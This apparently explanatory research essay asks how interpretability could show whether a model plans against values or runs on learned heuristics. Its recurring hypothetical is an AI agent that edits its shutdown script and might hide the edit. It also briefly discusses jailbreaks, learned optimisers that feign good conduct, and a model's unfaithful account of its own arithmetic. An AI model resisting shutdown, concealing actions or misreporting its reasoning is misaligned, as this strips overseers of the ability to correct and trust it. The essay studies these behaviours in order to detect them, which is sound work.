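# Using mechanistic interpretability to tell whether a model plans against values

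## What is and is not understood about how large networks work

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing simple arithmetic with a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and the largest language models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have trillions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that cause it. Researchers would like to use it to learn whether a model plans against values, meaning that it chooses an action by predicting what would follow and judging the predicted outcomes by standards it holds. The alternative is a heuristic, a learned rule that links a kind of situation to a response without predicting consequences.

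Planning and a learned response can produce the same behavior. Suppose an office gives an AI agent twenty files to process, and a notice appears that the computer will shut down after the tenth. The agent edits the shutdown script and carries on. It may have predicted that a shutdown would leave ten files undone, preferred to finish the job, and chosen the edit for that reason. Or training may have rewarded it so often for clearing error messages and locked files that it now removes anything blocking a task, without planning. The log of its actions would be the same in both cases, but its next actions might differ. If the agent can predict that someone will restore the script, it may hide the edit, whereas an agent with only the learned response would probably do nothing until it met another obstacle.

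In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. The team concluded that the model "was just really confused".

### Every number is visible

Very little about a neural network is hidden from its developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains in a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The architecture is usually a variant of the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network would do slightly better on an example, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers can then print out every weight and record every activation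 (the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input), whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to a human brain.

The developers lack an account of what all this arithmetic accomplishes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* stated in October 2023 that the company's researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour people see. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, makes a comparison with an older kind of program, Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have given the full meaning of any number in it, because they had put each one there for a purpose.

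People wrote down every operation a large network performs, so some academics object to calling these networks mysterious. But researchers still lack a higher-level explanation that connects the arithmetic to the behaviour. Without running the agent again, nobody could use a complete list of the multiplications that preceded the edit to the shutdown script to predict what the agent would do if the notice were worded differently.

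People at the leading laboratories have repeatedly said that they don't understand how large networks work. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a briefing to the US President, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. According to If Anyone Builds It, Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The same page quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Nanda "strongly seconded" this, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. OpenAI took the same position as a company in June 2024, when its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* opened by conceding that nobody there yet knew how to make sense of the neural activity in language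 models.

The admissions of 2025 were more detailed. In January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, said that developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind what their networks can do. In April, Amodei wrote that people outside the field were right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In November, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) said that the company designs the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that emerge. Some of these sources, including Amodei's essay, call for more interpretability research, which gives them a reason to stress how little is understood. However, the companies also sell these models, and claiming to understand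 them would be better for business.

Nanda's position is perhaps the most informative, because it changed. Around 2020 or 2021, Nanda hoped researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. In the 2025 interview, Nanda said this ambition "hasn't really panned out", but that partial understanding had already proved useful. How much assurance partial understanding can give about a frontier model is disputed.

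### Reading a network and changing it

Most of this research is about features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, often thousands long, and a "direction" is a fixed set of weights for adding them up. Researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the activations as a short list of active features. Amodei puts the number found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

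When researchers already know what they are looking for, they can use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read one piece of information from the activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, **w**·**a** + *b*, where **a** is the list of activations, and researchers fit the coefficients **w** and the constant *b* on examples whose answer they know. Nanda and colleagues used probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, including when the prompt contained a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. When an interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9%, Nanda called it technically true but less impressive than it sounds.

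The jailbroken models helped with the harmful requests, although the probes showed that their activations still marked those requests as harmful. The jailbreak had left that information in place but stopped it from leading to a refusal. Anyone who had only the probes' readings would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

The general weakness of decoding is that a probe detects information the network doesn't use as readily as information it does. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input, and some of it has no effect on what the network does next. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn that probes detect correlations and do not by themselves identify causal variables. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

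There are three common ways to test a guess about what causes a model's behavior. One is ablation, which sets a component to zero or removes it. If Anyone Builds It describes how the research lab Transluce tried this in late 2024 on a small Llama model that kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were linked to the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. This suggested a cause for the error, which the researchers tested by suppressing the activations for dates and verses. The model then gave the right answer.

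Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input. In an example from Amodei's essay, a Claude model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". To test whether the answer depends on this step, an experimenter could patch in the activations from the same question about San Francisco and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

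Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Anthropic did this with the bridge feature, and the bridge then came up in unrelated conversations with the resulting "Golden Gate Claude". If **d** is a direction of length one, steering replaces the activations **a** with **a** + α**d**, where α sets the strength. Ablating the same direction replaces **a** with **a** − (**a**·**d**)**d**, which removes the component along **d** and leaves the rest unchanged.

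The layer where a concept is easiest to read is often not the most effective place to remove it. In *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (2026), James Henry, who blogs about interpretability research, tested 17 concepts, including negation and sentiment, in 26 language models. In 304 of the 442 pairings, removing a concept just past the zone where it was easiest to read did more damage than removing it at the most readable layer. For negation in GPT-2-XL, removal at the most readable layer left 59% of the original separation between the concept and its opposite, while removal one layer later left 31%. In Google's Gemma models, the later layer did more damage only 44% of the time. These percentages are based on how well the concept still separates inside the network, not on what the model writes. Removing the concept at the most readable layer still had hundreds of times more effect than removing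 a random direction of the same size.

That comparison with a random direction is important because interventions can mislead too. A strong enough push can drive a network into states it would never reach on its own, so Golden Gate Claude shows that the bridge feature can take over a conversation, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general warning. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks, which have random weights and have learned nothing. Méloux and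 colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit rival hypotheses and state the uncertainty.

### The neuron findings of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the outlook for reading networks improved unexpectedly, through work on single neurons. These neurons are the units in the middle of a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. For years most of the field had considered single neurons hopeless to interpret. In one well-known case, a neuron in a network that processes images fired for the faces of cats but also for the front ends of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of them. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair,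 and 2 and 3 bread. Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers hoped they would undo this mixing.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish that view but gave it up in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing came from neurons' jobs expanding during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says that the percentages depend on how weak an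 activation one counts and what one accepts as a single job. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but it used different tools and a different model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Other evidence points the same way. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text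 with 95% accuracy.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons can be used to steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

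Replies followed within days. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's zeroing test on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. So even if every neuron is legible, an explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts that the neurons may be clean but expects the packing to persist in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. All of these tests used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points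 out that it is unknown whether the findings carry over to the laboratories' unpublished architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some of them do.

### From parts to decisions

Suppose the optimistic reading is right, and someone finds neurons dedicated to "shutdown", "unfinished task" and "edit file" in the agent that edited the shutdown script, all firing as it made the edit. We would expect this whether the agent foresaw the consequences of shutdown or had only learned a response to it. An agent that foresaw the consequences needs to represent the shutdown to predict what it would lead to, and an agent with a learned response needs to represent it as the trigger. The two explanations differ in how the parts act on each other, which a list of labelled parts leaves out.

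A circuit is a connected group of features that carries out some step, as in the Dallas example. In 2025, Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only a small number, by hand. The J-lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, translates internal activity into words, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a 2026 paper by the company. In a forum comment, the interpretability researcher Viswanath quotes a passage from the paper that raises the question of what the rest of the network is doing. Viswanath's own experiments on a Llama model suggest that the remainder also has causal effects.

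Even a causal experiment can fail to show which explanation is true if it changes the wrong thing. Ablating the "shutdown" neuron will probably stop the agent from editing the script in either case, because both explanations involve that neuron. Patching in activations from a run with no shutdown notice has the same problem. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to find an internal estimate of what each available action would lead to, and alter it without changing the representation of the notice. If the agent's choice then follows the altered estimate, a direct link from notice to edit cannot explain it.

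## What planning against values would look like inside a network

A network could contain an estimate of what each action would lead to and still not plan, because the estimate might have no effect on the network's actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for planning: the system forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it evaluates them by predicting their consequences; and the plans influence how it acts.

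Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), planning usually means consulting an explicit world model, a component whose job is to predict how the environment will change. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has such a component and tries out moves in it before choosing one. The Sokoban network doesn't, so the usual definition would have excluded it, though training might have produced something that serves the same purpose. Bush and colleagues therefore require only that an agent predict consequences in some way. Their definition is close to one they quote from neuroscience, which describes planning as choosing actions by "the desirability of their outcomes".

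Each condition needs different evidence. To show that a network forms plans, Bush and colleagues train probes to predict its future actions, or the effects of those actions, from its activations. They compare these with probes that receive only the raw input, because a probe might compute this information itself rather than read it from the network. To show that the network evaluates plans, they look for cases where it drops or repairs a bad plan before acting on it. To show that plans influence behaviour, they change the plan inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

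In an essay of February 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith singles out the condition about influence, which he calls planning-driven behaviour, and distinguishes it from the ability to search over plans, choose between them and carry them out. A language model might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with the effects of other words. People can plan too, but they often act without planning. The agent that edited the shutdown script could probably explain the downsides of a shutdown if asked. That would show that it can predict the consequences of a shutdown, but not that any such prediction led to the edit.

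### What values add

A planner also needs criteria for judging outcomes. In an earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith calls the criteria an AI applies to its plans "motivations". To count as values, these criteria should be separable from the plans and apply across situations. "Separable" means that the network evaluates outcomes separately from working out how to reach them, so that either process could change without the other. For example, if a driver switches a car's navigation system from the fastest route to one without tolls, its recommendations change all over the country while its map stays the same. A driver who has memorised the turns to work has no separate criterion that could be changed in this way.

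Suppose the office agent's standard is the number of files it would finish. That number should then affect its choices when the disk fills up, someone withdraws its permissions, or a colleague suggests stopping early. If the standard appears only when there is a shutdown notice, it is hard to distinguish from a rule about shutdown notices.

*locating values in the space of possibilities* argues that, for creatures like us, values can't be neatly separated from the way an agent divides up the possibilities. For instance, an agent that doesn't distinguish a paused task from an abandoned one can't prefer the pause. If it learns the distinction, its preferences may change even though nobody has changed its values. In a network, then, separability is probably a matter of degree, so an experimenter who edits a value should also measure how much the edit disturbs the network's predictions.

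### Two levers

In a simple example, a machine has two levers. Lever A always yields a coin, which is worth 3 to the operator, and lever B always yields food, which is worth 1.

A planner stores what each lever yields and what each yield is worth. When it has to act, it combines them:

*Q*(lever) = Σ *P*(outcome | lever) × *V*(outcome)

Here *P* is the probability that the lever produces the outcome, and *V* is the outcome's worth. Lever A scores 1 × 3 = 3 and lever B scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the planner presses A.

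A habit stores only one number per lever, the strength *w* of the tendency to press it. After each press, training changes *w* to *w* + 0.1 × (*r* − *w*), where *r* is the reward from that press. Once the system has tried both levers often enough, the strengths settle near 3 and 1, and it presses A, as the planner does.

Then the only shop that accepts the coins closes, and both systems receive this information away from the machine. The planner sets *V*(coin) to 0, compares 0 with 1, and presses B on its next turn. The habit still has strengths of 3 and 1, so it keeps pressing A. Each worthless coin lowers the strength of A by 10%, so after *n* presses it is 3 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the eleventh press. The habit then switches too, so an observer who arrived late would see both systems pressing B.

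Psychologists use the same idea in the outcome-devaluation test. They train an animal to press a lever for a food and then, away from the lever, make the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. When the animal returns to the lever, pressing produces no food, so the animal cannot learn the food's new value from the results. If it presses less than before, its pressing depended on the food's value to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) lists this test among the established measures of goal-directedness in people and describes habitual behaviour as relatively insensitive to the value of its goals.

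The internal counterpart would be to find where the network represents the value of a coin and set it to zero, by patching or steering, without changing its representations of the levers and what they yield. But a habit also contains numbers that look like values. The strength of 3 attached to lever A resembles an estimate of how good it is to press A, and setting that strength to zero would make the habit switch levers. The table shows which edits distinguish the two systems.

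| What the experimenter changes | The planner presses | The habit presses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A (3 against 1) | A (3 against 1) |
| The worth of a coin, from 3 to 0 | B (0 against 1) | A (it stores no such number) |
| The prediction, so that A yields food and B a coin | B (1 against 3) | A (it stores no such prediction) |
| The final score of lever A, from 3 to 0 | B (0 against 1) | B (0 against 1) |

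A second machine in another room would provide a further check. Suppose both systems have learned to use it, and handle C yields a coin while handle D yields food. In the planner, a single edit to the value of a coin changes the choice in both rooms. The habit has a separate strength for each handle and lever, so editing one leaves the others unchanged.

*Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023), by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, proposes something similar for real networks. It suggests that a planning network holds candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that probes might detect these. Finding such scores would be useful, but a habit can have scores too, as the last row of the table shows. The experimenter would also need to know what the scores were based on.

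### What training might produce

Researchers disagree about which kind of system training tends to create. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to one possibility, a learned optimiser, which it calls a "mesa-optimizer". The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for weights that do well on the developers' objective. Training might produce a network that also searches, and the network's objective might differ from the developers'.

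On this view, the algorithm inside the system matters, not what the system brings about. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants and people in a similar way. Plants evolved heuristics that work, while people also have goals of their own and sometimes pursue them even when they conflict with what evolution selects for, for example by deciding not to have children. They concede that their argument assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

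Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes something less unified. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, human values are influences on decisions ("shards") that particular contexts activate. Rewarding events create shards. Seeing a friend smile, for example, strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, and similar situations later activate the resulting shard. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

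In Pope and Turner's account, shards are more than reflexes because they can use a person's predictions to steer the person towards plans that seem likely to achieve a shard's goal. An agent with shards could therefore pass the devaluation test in one room and fail it in another, or treat a coin as worth 3 beside the machine and almost nothing in the kitchen. The theory began as an account of people, though, and doesn't specify how to recognise a shard in a network's activations.

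Others think of networks as collections of heuristics. On this view, some rules respond to the input and others to the output of earlier rules, and a "goal" is just an observer's summary of what they all do together. Studies of arithmetic and the board game Othello provide some of the best evidence. However, simple rules are also the easiest for researchers to find. And if any simple step counts as a heuristic, the view excludes nothing, because even a chess engine that searches millions of positions runs on simple steps.

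Planning can be built out of heuristics. The planner at the machine consists of a few simple rules: lever A gives a coin, lever B gives food, a coin is worth 3, food is worth 1, press the lever with the higher score. Any of these could be a learned lookup. The planner differs from the habit because it stores the worth of a coin once, and every rule that predicts a coin uses that value. Researchers who find only simple rules in a network still have to work out how the rules connect before they can conclude that it doesn't plan.

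This also suggests that tasks in which the goal keeps changing should put more pressure on a network to plan. Suppose a machine has ten levers and five possible outcomes, and each outcome may or may not be worth having on a given day. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of worthwhile outcomes. A system that stores a direct response to each combination needs 32 rules, whereas one that predicts and evaluates needs ten predictions, five values and a way to compare the results. If the same outcomes are always worth having, a single rule is enough. Even when the goal keeps changing, limited training may leave the network with a patchwork of rules.

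Learned optimisation and shard theory also overlap. An optimiser whose objective has many terms with context-dependent weights would be hard to tell from a collection of shards. In practice, the two differ in how widely a value applies. If editing a value in one kind of situation also changes choices in very different ones, that favours a unified objective, whereas if the effect stays local, shards are a better description.

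### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Watching what a system does would be a much easier way to settle all this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict it. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

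In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

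At the lever machine, the planner and the habit both score 0.69 for pursuing coins, because both always press A. Devaluing the coin doesn't separate their scores. MacDermott and colleagues give a system that always chooses the worst option the same score as one that always chooses the best, since neither pattern looks like an accident. So the habit still scores 0.69 while it collects worthless coins. They mention that one could make such scores negative, which would solve this problem, but we would still learn nothing about the mechanism.

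Another difficulty is that failing to reach a goal may be due to a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues address this by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable tool. Two random blocks make a tower of about 15 cm on average. If separate tests of the model's measuring ability imply that it could reach 18 cm, and it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The team tested eight models in the spring of 2025, all since superseded, and found that most did not fully use their abilities and often took too few measurements.

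But a high score wouldn't prove that a model plans. Everitt and colleagues also considered using the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but noted that language models can get stuck repeating the same output. A model that measures a block thirty times may be doing so to improve accuracy, or it may be stuck in a loop.

Good conduct is also ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimiser that understands what its developers reward and pursues it as a means to a different objective. An agent that never edits a shutdown script may value letting people interrupt it, or it may predict that an edit would lead its developers to retrain it. These two agents would behave the same way as long as they expected someone to notice an edit.

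Many different goals can explain the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues note that we can attribute an objective even to a brick, by scoring whatever it does as 1 and anything else as 0. More plausible goals can also be hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for some may be indistinguishable from one that is wandering about.

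Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a network doesn't remove this problem. They discuss a study that trained classifiers to estimate from a network's activations whether it was goal-directed. Such a classifier still has to distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system.

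We can test whether a planner's choice depends on a predicted outcome without knowing whether its goal is coins, money or shiny discs, so this uncertainty doesn't seem a good enough reason to give up on the question of planning. But an experimenter who lowers the value of "coin" may also lower the value of the other two, and would need further edits to tell them apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) agrees that there is no established method for attributing goals, and proposes combining behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model.

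Behaviour can fall short even when we know that a system plans and what it is aiming for. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always picks the one it expects to work better. In training, treatment 1 works for three patients in five and treatment 0 for two in five, and the AI has learned this correctly. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything the AI has observed:

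| The AI's internal model | Treatment 1 works for | Treatment 0 works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 | Treatment 0 |

The AI's record doesn't show which of these models it has learned, so nobody could predict from the record what it would prescribe. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in other cases the record does rule out some choices. This is more likely when the new condition was already common in training.

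### What experiments on behaviour can still show

Experimenters can do more than watch, of course. In 2016 the computer scientists Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved that someone who can freely change what an agent's actions lead to can recover its reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. (Doubling all the rewards changes no choices, for example, so no experiment on choices can reveal their absolute size.)

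Suppose lever A on the lever machine yields a coin with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, while B still always yields food. The planner compares 3*p* with 1, so it switches to B when *p* drops below one third. The experimenter can infer from the switching point that the planner values a coin three times as much as food.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent has the same reward function throughout, understands each new environment, and acts optimally in all of them. Such an agent already responds to the consequences of its actions, so the proof assumes much of what we wanted to find out. An experimenter who made these assumptions about the habit and saw it still pressing A at *p* = 0 might conclude that it values pressing A for its own sake.

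Behavioural experiments can still narrow down the possibilities. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that many algorithms can solve the same task, but argue that carefully designed studies of edge cases and breakdowns can reveal signs of a particular one. The devaluation test is one such study, and it is quite convincing for a simple system that has never encountered a change in value.

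Making a prize worthless and checking whether behaviour changes is a less conclusive test of planning in a large language model. The training text is full of people who stop wanting things and change their behaviour, so the model may have learned a rule like "if the prize is worthless, choose the other option". It may also recognise the test and give the response the experimenter seems to favour. Editing the model's internal representation of the prize's value avoids putting a cue in the input, but researchers have to find that representation first.

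### Situations unlike training

The difference between the two kinds of system matters most when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it had learned to value red things and plan routes to them, it would navigate competently to one of the red objects. An agent that had only learned which way to turn at familiar junctions would be more likely to get lost.

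This makes a planner with the wrong values especially dangerous, because it can use its abilities in ways that nobody trained or anticipated. If the office agent is a planner, it might try to get around a shutdown announced by phone as readily as one announced in a notice. But a large collection of heuristics may cover many situations, and a planner may predict badly in unfamiliar ones. Heuristics can also do serious harm without any planning.

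If a single standard guides an agent's choices across situations, correcting it should improve behaviour in all of them, including ones its developers haven't thought of. If the agent relies on separate heuristics, developers may have to find and correct each one, and confirming that one is gone may give them little evidence about the rest.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do much useful work without coherent, planning-driven behaviour, but expects companies to build systems that have it because they want agents that can run a company or carry out a week-long coding project.

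## Arithmetic and Othello solved by many separate rules

Schoolchildren learn to subtract by starting with the last digits, borrowing when necessary, and moving left. This short procedure works for numbers of any length. A language model that subtracts correctly might have learned this procedure or another general one, or it might have memorised answers from its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something in between in four language models. Thousands of neurons each responded to a simple numerical pattern and made the answers that fit it a little more likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

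The models are now old, and the largest was Llama3-70B. They had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. The team used activation patching and found that a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

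Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly these neurons fired for different pairs of numbers. Some fire when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to digits, such as a 5 in the tens place, or to special cases, such as subtracting a number from itself. The team counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most activated it had at least a 60% overlap with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

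### Working out 226 − 68

Each active neuron raises the scores of some answers, and the model favours the answer with the highest total:

score(*r*) = Σ *a*ₙ × *v*ₙ(*r*)

Here *a*ₙ is how strongly neuron *n* fires on the prompt, and *v*ₙ(*r*) is how much it favours the answer *r* when it fires.

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. The correct answer, 158, is in this range, but so are thirty other numbers. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only two more rules apply. One favours results that end in 8, since 16 − 8 = 8, and the other favours results with a 5 in the tens place. If each rule adds one point, the scores are:

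| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though no single rule is enough to pick it out. The model gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^score, so if these were the only candidates, 158 would have a probability of 48%. If four neurons followed each rule, so that each rule added four points, the probability would be 95%.

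To check that the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the prompts the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. For each prompt, the team then ablated neurons whose rules applied to it, which reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. Ablating 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version of Pythia-6.9B they tested, including those saved earlier in training. On their project page, the team concludes that a separate algorithm is unlikely.

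Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, showed that Llama-3 models use a shared core of arithmetic heuristic neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected the answer in over 97% of addition and subtraction cases.

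Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models' choices fitted a weighted combination of two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, better than they fitted a comparison of the lengths converted to the same unit. In one Qwen3 model, the two cues explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, compared with 69% for the true difference in length.

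### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how these features affect one another. They used the map to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing features in the original model.

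Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

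Haiku gets from 6 and 9 to 5 by lookup, but it uses this lookup in surprisingly varied places. The same feature is active when Haiku predicts the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A simple rule can therefore be quite general, if the rest of the network activates it in the right contexts.

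When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the trace for that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process. Likewise, if the agent that edited the shutdown script said it had foreseen ten unfinished files, it might only be giving the reason a person would give.

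The traces are incomplete, though. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model is doing. Haiku may have other ways of adding 36 and 59 that don't appear in the trace.

### A record of the Othello board

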